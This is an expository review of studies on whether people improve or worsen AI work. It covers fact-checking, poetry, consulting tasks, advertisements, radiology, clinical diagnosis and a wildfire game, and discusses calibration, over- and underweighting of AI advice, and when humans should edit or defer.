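| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

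With the newer model, involving a person in every case lowers accuracy by more than three points, and even the best split of cases between people and the model adds less than half a point. The participants were ordinary people recruited online, and the best split would presumably give professional fact-checkers more of the cases. But Sol was probably more accurate than its score, because 12 of the 20 "errors" the economists audited came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

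A split like this needs confidence scores that match how often the model is right. An organisation can correct a model's scores if it has enough past cases with known answers, but it has to keep doing so as the cases and the model change. Nobody will see the errors that the AI makes confidently, which is a serious drawback with models that guess at facts they don't know. Automating a case means only that a person would have been wrong more often, so the AI's answer may still be wrong.

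### No free lunch

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for combining a person's judgement with an AI's can do worse than the less accurate of the two, unless the rule in effect always follows the person or always follows the AI. The theorem covers yes-or-no questions where the person and the AI each give a calibrated probability, the rule turns the two probabilities into an answer, and performance is measured only by how often the answer is right.

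A small example, built in the way their proof works, shows how sensible rules fail. Take 17 claims, of which 3 are true.

- The AI gives a probability of 60% to five claims, the 3 true ones and 2 false ones. It is certain that the other 12 are false.
- The person gives 20% to fifteen claims, the 3 true ones and those 12 false ones. The person is certain that the other 2 are false.

The person and the AI are both perfectly calibrated. On the 3 true claims among the first 17, the AI leans towards "true" and the person leans more strongly towards "false". Following whoever is more confident therefore gives the wrong answer on all 3, and so does averaging their probabilities. Over all 17 claims, the AI alone would have made 2 errors and the person alone 3. If we add another 17 claims with the roles reversed, the person and the AI each make 5 errors over the 34 claims, while either method of combining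 their judgments makes 6.

The rule fails because calibration describes each judge separately. The person gave fifteen claims a 20% chance of being true, and 3 of them were, so the 20% is correct on average. But all 3 are among the claims the AI rated at 60%, and you can't tell that from the two percentages.

The theorem concerns what combinations can guarantee, not how often they fail. Peng and colleagues leave open whether it extends to questions with more than two answers or to other measures of success. It also assumes that nobody has data on how the two judges' answers relate. It therefore doesn't apply to the fact-checking split, because Agarwal and colleagues had measured how often people were right at each level of the AI's confidence. A reviewer who reads the case itself can also use information that the two probabilities leave out.

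Peng and colleagues point to one safe arrangement, in which the AI decides and a person overrules it only when certain. For example, a lawyer might strike out a citation after finding that the case doesn't exist. In the break-even formula, such a reviewer has a false-correction rate of zero, so the break-even error rate is also zero and review can't reduce accuracy, though it still takes time. This holds only if the reviewer is right whenever they feel certain. In the fact-checking experiment, people often reported that a statement was definitely false, and 29% of those statements were true.

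### When errors become rare

All these formulas treat *c* and *f* as fixed, but they probably aren't. In Lijo's model, even a perfectly rational reviewer catches 96% of the errors when 20% of drafts are wrong, 58% when 2% are, and none once the rate falls below 0.85%, because checking is no longer worth the time. Real reviewers also get bored, and someone else often bears the consequences of the errors they miss. Gérard Cachon, who studies operations at the Wharton School, argues in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that motivating workers to inspect carefully becomes more expensive as AI improves, since they can see that they are unlikely to find anything.

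Some evidence suggests this happens with people. Participants in the fact-checking experiment spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certain to be true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. However, their own judgement became only modestly worse, and they were paid for each correct answer.

Lijo tested how false confidence affects an AI reviewer that was given nine figures to check in each business brief. When its instructions put the drafting model's error rate at a tenth of the true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. When given the true rate, it let none through. The test used a single model with explicit costs in its prompt, so it isn't evidence about human boredom.

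It is less clear what happens to *f*. A reviewer who stops reading and approves everything spoils nothing, so review wastes money but does no harm. Review does harm when the reviewer reads less carefully but still feels obliged to change something, or can no longer tell when a better model is right. If *c* falls from 50% to 20% while *f* stays at 5%, the break-even error rate rises from 9.1% to 20%, and review that raised a 5% error rate to 7.25% now raises it to 8.75%. A catch rate measured on an older, worse model is therefore likely to make review of the new one look better than it is.

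## Experiments on selecting and editing AI work

*Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou* (Köbis and Mossink, 2020) was an early test of whether human selection improves a language model's output. The researchers gave GPT-2 the opening lines of human poems and had it write the rest. They either drew one of its poems at random or picked the best one, paired it with a human poem, and rewarded readers for telling the two apart. Across two experiments with 830 participants, readers could identify the randomly drawn poems as AI-written but not the hand-picked ones. Both kinds of poem came from the same samples, so the difference was due to selection alone.

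*The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) summarises a similar test that Hitsuwari and colleagues later ran with haiku. Readers couldn't tell AI haiku from human ones. They rated AI haiku in which a person had intervened as the most beautiful, and rated haiku the AI produced without help about the same as human ones.

By 2024, general readers no longer seemed to need a person to select AI poems for them. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in the style of ten famous poets and used the first five it wrote for each, regardless of quality. Their 1,634 readers correctly identified whether a poem was by a human or AI 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance. Another 696 people rated a sample of the poems, and the AI's scored higher on 13 of 14 qualities, all except originality.

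In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024) found almost no original thought or phrase in the fifty AI poems. One was the opening of the *Canterbury Tales*, which anyone selecting poems for a collection would have thrown out. Davis also showed that the AI and human poems were easy to tell apart, and that readers did badly because they didn't know what to look for. A rule that attributes Shakespearean sonnets, single couplets and four-line stanzas with simple rhyme schemes to ChatGPT is right about 88% of the time on both sets of poems.

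Davis accepts Porter and Machery's explanation that readers preferred the AI poems because they are easier to understand. Most participants read poetry at most a few times a year, and Davis thinks that such a reader may reasonably prefer a cheerful, shallow poem to a difficult one by Whitman, though that preference doesn't make it the better poem. The experiment therefore suggests that casual readers don't need an editor to choose for them, but it doesn't show whether an editor could get better poems out of the model.

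### Readers who know poetry

Newer tests with better-informed readers have given mixed results. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 people who knew English poetry correctly identified 45% of the AI poems and 43% of the human ones. However, the paper deserves little weight because it reports that they misjudged 83% of the human poems, while its own counts give 57.5%.

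*Creating a digital poet* (2026) tested whether 50 humanities students and graduates could tell poems by established poets from poems by an AI poet called Naomi Efron. The participants labelled 54% of the human poems and 52% of the AI poems as human. The researchers had chosen the 18 AI poems to avoid near-duplicates and cover more topics, so the test used curated output, even if the poems weren't chosen for quality.

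Readers with more specialised training did notice a difference. In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), five people majoring in Korean literature ranked sets of three poems by how naturally they read as human work. Each set had one poem by a human, one that GPT-5.2 wrote without guidance, and one that it wrote with guidance on measurable features of form. The human poems averaged 48.8 points out of 80, the guided ones 45.0 and the unguided ones 26.2. The gap between the human and guided poems could be chance, but five judges are too few to show that the two are equally good. If such guidance works more widely, some of what an editor used to add afterwards could go into the instructions instead.

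None of these three tests used a current model to repeat Köbis and Mossink's comparison of random and hand-picked poems. The experiment would be cheap, and with expert readers it would measure how much selection still improves the poems.

### Consultants, analysts and managers

The experiment most directly relevant to editing studied office work. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through the online research platform Prolific. Participants had to earn more than $40,000, have at least a year's experience, and pass a screening survey that removed about 90% of applicants. Nearly half had worked in their field for five years or more.

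Merali randomly assigned participants to work with one of 13 language models, through a plain chat interface, or without AI. Their tasks were typical of their profession and took 26 minutes on average. One was to choose a steel supplier for a transit hub, and another was to plan a cosmetics company's response to a viral complaint. People with over five years' experience in the field graded the results on a scale up to 7. Participants earned $15 for a submission graded 2 or higher, and another $15 if it was graded 5 or higher.

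Five of the nine tasks needed only analysis and writing. For these, Merali also collected answers from the models alone and had them graded with the same rubric. People averaged 3.52 without AI and 4.34 with it. The table compares these scores with those of the models alone.

| Models | AI alone | Person with AI | Person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | about 3.3 to 3.7 | about 4.3 | 3.52 |
| Strongest | about 5.0 to 6.0 | about 4.3 | 3.52 |

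Grades for AI working alone rose by 0.51 points for every tenfold increase in training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), and the best models averaged above 6. Grades for people working with AI stayed near 4.35 whichever model they used. Merali concludes that people improve weak drafts but "actively degrade" strong ones.

Access to AI still raised participants' total earnings per minute, including bonuses, by 146% across all nine tasks. An employer who compared only people with and without AI would have seen this gain, but not that the best models did better alone.

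The basic pattern is probably real. The assisted grades fell by 0.03 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true trend could be a rise of up to about a quarter of a point, but a rise of half a point is unlikely. The gap between the two slopes is about two and a half times its standard error. However, that calculation treats all the answers as independent, and the AI-alone answers came from only 11 models.

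The size of the loss is much less certain. Merali had 109 AI-alone answers, or about ten per model. If their scores varied as much as people's did, each model's average would have a standard error of about half a point, and the highest of the 11 averages is likely to be above that model's true average. The true loss from involving a person with the best model could easily be one point instead of nearly two.

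### Did people spoil good drafts?

Merali compares average grades and does not trace any draft from the chatbot to the final submission. The AI-alone answers are what a model produces when given the task. A participant might have pasted in the whole task, asked two questions about it, or written most of the memo unaided. On average, participants rated their use of the chatbot at 3.59 out of 5. Those who never asked for a full draft could not have made a strong AI draft worse by editing it.

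The results for weaker models also fit poorly with the idea that people drag work towards their own level. People and weak models each scored about 3.5 alone but 4.3 together, which is synergy. If people had only mixed their own work with the AI's, joint scores should have kept rising as the AI improved. Joint scores stayed flat instead, which makes more sense if participants used every model for roughly the same limited help, such as an outline or better phrasing.

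Haste explains the flat line only if it also made people write poor prompts. Participants had a reason to hurry, because pay per task was fixed and a grade of 7 earned no more than a 5. But someone in a hurry with a strong model should have pasted in its answer and collected $30, which would have produced grades near 6. Participants also did not clearly use better models to work faster. Among AI users on these five tasks, time fell by only about 5% per tenfold increase in compute, which is well within the noise.

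The rule for withholding pay may be another cause. Submissions graded 0 or 1 earned nothing, and Merali writes that such grades typically indicated a failure to follow instructions or "evidence of bot usage". Participants who knew this had a reason to rewrite good AI text until it sounded like them, even though the experiment had given them the AI. Office staff who hide their use of AI would have the same incentive.

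The participants' skill also matters. They averaged 3.52 alone, well below the bonus threshold, so the best models were much better than they were at these tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis suggests a loss in that situation. Merali's data can't rule out that a partner at a consulting firm whose own work would earn a 6 might improve the same draft.

The graders may also have favoured the models' style. Strong models write long, orderly and confident answers, and graders using a rubric for memos could score these higher even where the content is no better. A participant who corrected a calculation but made the prose rougher might then lose points for a useful edit. Some tasks had checkable content, such as confidence intervals for four website designs, so a separate count of errors would help.

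Finally, the five tasks suit a model working alone, because the prompt contains nearly everything it needs. A real procurement manager might know something the prompt leaves out, such as that one of the steel suppliers is about to lose its best engineers. Only one of the nine tasks asked participants to correct an existing draft, a report on Greece full of suspect numbers. Merali classed that task as "agentic", meaning that it required several steps with outside tools or documents, and left the agentic tasks out of the comparison with AI alone. The main evidence that editing does harm therefore comes from tasks that didn't require participants to edit an existing draft.

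### A design that would separate the explanations

The easiest check would use records from the original experiment, since participants reached the models through a website that monitored their use. Graders could score the best full answer each participant got from the chatbot. If those answers scored 6, compared with 4.35 for the submissions, participants made them worse. If they scored around 4.5, the loss came from how participants used the chatbot, and better training in prompting might recover it.

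A new experiment could then hand every participant a finished draft of known grade, from a randomly chosen model, and let them submit it unchanged. Comparing grades before and after would give the effect of editing directly. To test the other explanations, the experimenter could:

- pay some participants for every extra grade point, and assure everyone that AI text is welcome;
- include experts whose unaided work scores as high as the best models;
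- give some participants relevant facts that the model never saw;
- hide the source of each answer from the graders, and have a second panel count factual errors.

Merali's reading would be hard to dispute if editing lowered the grades of strong drafts even when well-paid experts did it. If only the weaker participants lowered them, the finding would instead be about who should edit.

Some studies already come close to part of this design. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors revised scientific abstracts written by people or by AI. They changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI abstracts, but authors with doctorates edited the AI abstracts more than the human ones. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that human revision did not improve the final quality of abstracts, despite an average of 300 edits per session. Editors improved the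 weakest passages, mainly by replacing text, and did less for the better ones. The editing looks more like wasted effort than damage, although measures such as structure and coherence wouldn't show whether an editor had corrected a fact.

In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), beginners writing audio description (narration of a video for blind viewers) also made far fewer major rewrites when they worked from the better of two sets of AI drafts. The better drafts more than halved the time the work took, though the beginners still made substantial changes to content, timing, structure and style. They sometimes missed subtle inaccuracies or stuck too closely to the draft's wording because they trusted it too much, which is the opposite of the problem Merali describes.

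A better model can improve assisted work in some settings. *The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (2026) found that more advanced models improved the content and organisation, as well as the grammar, of essays by students writing in English as a foreign language. Perhaps these students kept more of what the model wrote. According to the study, the improvement can hide how well a student really writes. This matters in a school but less to someone who only needs the essay.

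What people are paid for also affects how much AI text they keep. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), participants rewarded for originality used less AI text word for word than those rewarded for technical quality. Their writing was more varied but technically somewhat weaker. So whether an edit counts as an improvement can depend on what the employer wants.

The study also suggests that people's changes make AI drafts less generic, a benefit that grades for single pieces don't measure. Full drafts by AI were strikingly alike, and many stories opened with "I woke up...". People's changes moved the drafts away from this generic voice, but the assisted texts were still more alike than texts by people working alone. This similarity hardly matters for one short story, but it would be noticeable across the fifty that a magazine might print in a year.

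People can also improve AI text without editing it themselves. On the social network X, readers comment on AI-drafted Community Notes, which add context to misleading posts, and a language model rewrites the notes in response. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) found that notes generally improved with sustained revision and that longer chains of revision came with larger gains, though progress was rarely steady. The study was observational, so the notes that attracted more revision may have differed from the others from the start.

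### Advertisements

Advertising has an advantage over memos and poems as a test because researchers can count clicks instead of relying on graders. In the New York University and Emory study that Kahn described, advertisements made entirely by AI did best. Their clickthrough rate was up to 19% higher in the field, according to the abstract in Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025).

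Kahn wrote that human designs modified by AI did worse than the originals. The abstract reports only "no significant improvement", and The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports that they sometimes did worse. The AI had to work within an existing picture, for example by replacing its background or a face, and consumers found the results less realistic. This is a reason to doubt the value of having AI edit human designs, but it isn't evidence against having designers edit AI designs.

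Disclosing the AI's involvement cut clickthrough by up to 31.5%. The Decoder reports that this was relative to unlabelled human advertisements. If so, the label more than eliminated the AI's advantage. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller effect in a survey experiment with 800 people. Participants preferred the AI's advertisements 59.1% to 40.9%. When people correctly recognised that the advertisements were AI-generated, there was a penalty of 21.2 percentage points, but they still preferred them. Survey participants don't have to act on their choices, so clicks are probably the better guide to how a label affects sales.

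In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) tested people who worked alongside an AI instead of editing its finished work. They randomly assigned 2,234 people to work in pairs, either with another person or with an AI agent. The pairs made 11,024 advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could write copy, choose pictures and generate new ones, but only people could submit an advertisement.

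In an experiment by Ju and Aral, teams of a human and an AI produced 50% more advertisements per worker than teams of two humans. Independent raters judged the human-AI teams' text to be better, but the two-human teams produced better images. When the advertisements ran on X, with about 5 million impressions, the two kinds of team performed about equally well overall. The image results suggest that human judgement helped in choosing pictures, at least with DALL-E 3, an image generator that is now old.

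People with an AI partner made 73% fewer direct edits to the copy. Those who delegated more got better text, but their advertisements were also more alike. Ju and Aral did not assign the amount of delegation at random, so people who delegated more may have differed in other ways, such as giving clearer instructions. They also did not have the agent work alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether its human partners improved its text or simply submitted it.

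### Who should pick the winner

A company that can test drafts on its customers doesn't need a person or a model to pick the winner. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this with a promotional email. A language model wrote five variants of a human-written message. A second, much smaller model, which Meta had trained on earlier experiments, ranked them, and the first model used the ranking to write five more. People reviewed the top variant from each run. Meta then sent 40 AI-written messages and 10 human-written ones to 5.1 million recipients, increasingly sending the messages that people opened most.

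The best AI message had a 45.1% higher open rate than the best human one, and the six most successful messages were all written by the AI. In two smaller experiments, the AI's lead was 46.7% and 36.2%. But the AI had four times as many entries as the humans in the main test. If its messages had been no better than the human ones, it would still have taken all six top places about 24% of the time. At most about half of the AI's messages beat the average human one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that testing many drafts helps than that AI writes better copy, though AI makes that many drafts easy to produce.

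The ranking model was poor at picking the best messages. The message it ranked first finished 43rd out of 50, the eventual winner was 19th on its list, and none of its top ten beat the best human message. It was still useful for drawing up a long list, because its top 30 included five of the six messages that beat the best human one. In a simulation based on the results, a test with about 10,000 recipients was enough to find one of them. Lee and colleagues did not ask copywriters to predict the winner, so the results don't show whether people would select any better than the model.

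*AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (INFORMS, 2026) reports on a study in which an AI system's advertisements got more clicks than those made by human designers or by a model optimised only for aesthetics. A person who picks the best-looking of ten advertisements may therefore not be picking the one that would get the most clicks.

Many drafts can't be tested live, because there is only one client or because a bad version would do harm, so a person or a model has to judge them in advance. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grzes and colleagues, 2025) compared model and human judges on 90 poems, using place of publication as the measure of quality. Rankings by Claude 3 Opus, now a very old model, had a correlation of 0.87 with that measure, compared with 0.38 for the best evaluation by human non-experts.

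The method favored the model somewhat. Sawicki and colleagues showed it 15 poems at a time, five from each of three levels of quality, and averaged its scores over 100 such batches. Telling good poems from bad ones is also easier than choosing among ten drafts that one model wrote to the same instructions. In Landesberg's test of that harder task, GPT-5's scores were much less reliable. Claude also outperformed only non-experts, whereas a magazine would ask its poetry editor to choose.

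## Experiments on decisions made with AI advice

Far more experiments have tested people who decide with AI advice than people who edit AI drafts. In a typical experiment, a participant studies a case, such as an X-ray or a hotel review that may be fake, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

Most of the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024 were of this kind. The studies came out between January 2020 and June 2023. The 106 experiments gave 370 effect sizes because many had several conditions or measures.

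On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with an effect size (Hedges' *g*) of −0.23. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the combination would score 2.3 points below the better of the two and 6.4 points above people working alone. However, Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favoured studies showing a gain over people working alone.

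| Experiments | Average effect against the better party alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Deciding among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The decision tasks included classifying deepfakes, forecasting demand and diagnosing patients, according to MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024). The creative tasks included summarising social media posts and generating images. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work suits collaboration between people and AI because it mixes inspiration, which people supply, with routine filling-in, which AI does well. But only 34 effect sizes came from creative tasks, and the true average gain could be zero.

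Newer evidence makes that gain look doubtful. In the same researchers' 2026 analysis of generative AI, people working with AI again did worse than the better of the two alone, and Merali's office workers did worse than the best models. Not all work with generative AI is creative, so the comparison is rough.

The results also varied greatly, and chance explains almost none of the variation. The average of −0.23 is therefore a poor guide to any particular workplace, and it is much more useful to know whether the human or the AI performed better alone. Designers often add an explanation of the AI's answer or a statement of its confidence, but neither made a significant difference.

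The literature search ended about three months after OpenAI released GPT-4, so the meta-analysis provides no direct evidence about current models. If AI now outperforms people at more tasks, more workplaces should resemble the experiments with an average loss of 0.54. But nobody knows whether the loss is as large when the AI is a chatbot that can answer questions about its reasoning.

### Few participants could learn when to trust the AI

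A participant who never finds out which answers were right can't learn whether the AI is better. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only 10 told any participants the correct answers. The typical study had one session of 30 cases, with no practice or feedback.

Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also gave explanations. With explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations. With both, they did better by 0.30, although the plausible range runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Explanations may only make the AI's advice more persuasive until people can check that advice against results.

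This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give. Only 24 effect sizes came from conditions with both feedback and explanations, and none of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call their evidence tentative. An experiment that randomly assigned feedback would settle the matter and would be simple enough to run.

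Two later reviews of medical studies seem to disagree. Liu and colleagues analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI improved clinicians' performance, but that clinicians with AI rarely outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone, according to the abstract quoted in HIFA's *Generative AI and the clinical encounter*. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies up to October 2025 and found that most reported benefits from combining the two. But a team can perform better than doctors alone while still performing worse than the AI alone, and the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently. Most also measured short-term performance on a task rather than patient outcomes.

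### Why good advice didn't help radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how people use AI advice. The researchers hired 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists worked with and without the AI's estimated probability of each condition, and with and without the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). The AI saw only the X-ray. Five chest specialists, who had both the X-rays and the histories, supplied the reference diagnoses.

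The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. Their own estimates did move about 18% closer to the AI's, and only 16% of those surveyed called the AI inaccurate. Seeing the patient's clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average didn't change because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. The AI's estimates helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when it was unsure. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were correctly confident that nothing was there. More information can't lower the average accuracy of someone who combines it correctly, so the radiologists must have been combining it badly.

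Agarwal and colleagues modelled this with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

log-odds after seeing the AI = *d* × own log-odds + *b* × strength of the AI's evidence

For someone who weighs evidence correctly, *b* and *d* are both 1, and the last term includes only what the AI adds to what the person already knows. The radiologists' *d* was 0.88, but their *b* was only 0.26, so they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the correct weight. They also treated all of that evidence as new, although it came from the same X-ray they were looking at.

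Suppose 20% of patients have a condition. After reading the X-ray and the history, a radiologist puts one patient's chance at 10%, while the AI gives 40%. Because 40% is above the usual 20%, it looks like evidence of disease, and a radiologist with the estimated weights moves to about 16%. But if the AI was responding to a shadow that the radiologist had already seen and explained from the history, its estimate adds no information, and the radiologist should have stayed at 10%.

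A person who gives the AI too little weight still moves in the right direction, but not far enough, so they only lose some of the benefit of good advice. Double counting can move them in the wrong direction. Of the models that Agarwal and colleagues tested, only the one that included both errors reproduced the harm from uncertain predictions.

Encouraging radiologists to trust the AI more is therefore risky. If the radiologist in the example gave the AI full weight, the estimate would rise to about 28%, further from the right answer. More trust would help when the AI's predictions are confident, but in cases like this one, giving the AI low weight limits the error from double counting.

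Moehring has suggested a different remedy, according to Wharton Human AI Research. A slightly less accurate AI may work better alongside a person if it is trained on information the person doesn't have. Agarwal and colleagues' calculations favour giving most patients either to the AI alone or to a radiologist working without it. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more patients would do best with a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate.

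The AI in this experiment was an academic system from 2019. Accuracy was measured as agreement with the five specialists, because most chest conditions have no definitive test. But *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on how AI recommendations change people's beliefs, also found the underweighting, so it isn't unique to this group.

The lack of definitive tests also means radiologists get little of the feedback Berger and colleagues recommend, but how they use AI may still change with experience. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that flags possible blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of these flags at first, but only 12% by the second year. Patient mortality did not change. Rejection rates alone don't show whether the radiologists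 had learned that the AI was usually right or had stopped checking as carefully.

### Doctors and language models

Language models can work through a whole written case, so AI competes with doctors at reasoning as well as at reading scans. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, GPT-4 alone reached a median score of 92% in a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues. Doctors who could use it reached 76%, barely more than the 74% scored by doctors with only conventional resources, such as search engines and medical databases.

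The researchers suspected that the doctors didn't know how to use a chatbot well. *From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a more structured arrangement on the same cases with the same scoring. The doctor and a specially instructed version of GPT-4 each analysed the case. The model then summarised where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each diagnosis. The doctor could discuss the summary and comments before giving a final answer.

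| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, Gallo and colleagues, GPT-4 in a plain chat (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI answers first (averages) | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor answers first (averages) | 75% | 82% | 87% |

The AI working alone did about equally well in the two trials, with a median of 89.5% in the second. A better model therefore doesn't explain why the doctors gained so much more in the second trial. Everett and colleagues credit the new arrangement, and they may be right. But about a third of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one, so some of the gain may have come from another year's practice with chatbots.

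*Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, a smaller comparison on five cases, reported average scores of 28.97 for doctors, 33.62 for doctors with AI and 33.80 for AI alone. As in Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors improved greatly with AI and scored about as well as AI alone. Neither study found synergy or a clear loss from including a doctor.

Both studies are small. Everett and colleagues tested 70 doctors on up to six written cases, and scored only 30 answers from the AI alone. Written cases also leave out much of a doctor's job, because somebody has already asked the patient the right questions and ordered the tests.

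### Who should answer first

Everett and colleagues ran a trial to test whether doctors should see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. Doctors who saw it first scored three points higher overall, but the difference could easily be chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. Seeing the AI's opinion first gave a significant advantage of 8.9 points on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that a doctor would act on.

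Liu and colleagues' review, summarised in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside the case than when one party handed its finished work to the other. If the AI is better than the doctor, being influenced by it will usually help. This weakens the usual argument for having the doctor go first, which is that it protects their independence.

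Doctors who went first also influenced the AI. Although the model was instructed to disregard the doctor's view, its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the cases sampled when it had already read them, compared with 3% when it had not. A second opinion from a model that has read the first is therefore worth less than it seems. A hospital could avoid this by running the model on the case alone and hiding its answer until the doctor has finished.

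Among doctors who gave their own answer first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw the AI's answer and fell in 8%. The trial wasn't designed to show how serious those declines would have been for patients.

### Would patients do better with AI alone?

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026), Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argue that doctors who step in to correct autonomous AI will probably make its results worse. They expect such AI to be ready for some, perhaps many, medical workflows by 2030, and reject the view that AI-aided physicians will offer the best care and AI alone the "economy class".

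Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes two studies comparing AI with physicians. In one, OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internists on a subset of 302. In the other, a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, though the physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

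These results show that AI can diagnose difficult written cases better than unaided doctors. Neither study had doctors working with the AI, so the results don't show that adding a doctor makes the AI worse. The argument for that claim rests mainly on Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis and Liu and colleagues' review. Trials with language models have had mixed results. Doctors with GPT-4 scored far below the model alone in 2024, but close to it in Everett and colleagues' structured arrangement. The harm that Emanuel and colleagues predict may therefore depend on how the doctor and the AI work together.

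Medical Economics notes that two of the essay's four authors have a financial interest in the answer. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in that company and in OpenAI. The American Medical Association disagrees with them, but its chief executive, John Whyte, offered little evidence in the reply Axios reported. He instead asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Patients' preferences matter, but they don't show which arrangement makes fewer mistakes.

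According to the essay, radiology is an exception where AI and doctors together still work best, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. The AI in Agarwal and colleagues' study did beat most radiologists, but only on the conditions they tested, and it lacked the clinical history that the radiologists found useful.

### Assigning mammograms by risk

AI advice to radiologists did improve results in a large Swedish trial. Two radiologists usually read every mammogram. In the trial, an AI first gave each scan a risk score, then one radiologist read the lower-risk scans and two read the highest-risk ones. The radiologists could also see what the AI had marked as suspicious.

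Gommers and colleagues (2026) report the full results for about 106,000 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, while two radiologists without AI detected 73.8%, and it did not cause more false alarms. AI had cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% in interim results, according to a January 2026 report by the cancer news service ecancer.

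Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, so detecting more cancers isn't a benefit in itself. A better measure is how many cancers appear between screenings, because these were either missed by screening or grew quickly. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that the new arrangement was at least as good as the old one and took much less work.

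The trial doesn't show synergy, because no group of women had their scans read by AI alone. It also changed both the number of readers and the information they saw, so it can't show how much each contributed. But it involved real patients and was far larger than any of the laboratory experiments.

### Letting the AI narrow the choices

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) achieved synergy in a game. The 1,600 players fought a wildfire on a ten-by-ten map. At each step, a player chose one burning tile to put out, and the fire then spread at random from the others.

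An AI had learned to score every possible move. The system removed the moves that scored too far below the best and let the player choose from the rest, rather than recommending one. A single setting controlled how large a gap was allowed. At zero, the player had almost no choice and in effect made the AI's moves, while at one, every move was available and the player chose without the AI's help.

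At the best setting, players did 29.65% better than people playing alone and 2.31% better than the AI. The score counts tiles lost to the fire, so these percentages are roughly reductions in damage. The gain over the AI is small but statistically significant. It may be slightly too high, because the researchers tried about 45 settings and reported the best one, whose result was probably helped by luck.

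The arrangement works because it limits the damage from a player's mistakes. A player who misjudges the fire can only choose a move that the AI scores nearly as high as its top move. When the AI scores several moves almost equally, the player's judgement can still improve the choice. The settings range from pure AI to pure human play, so a designer with enough data can always find one that does at least as well as the better of the two.

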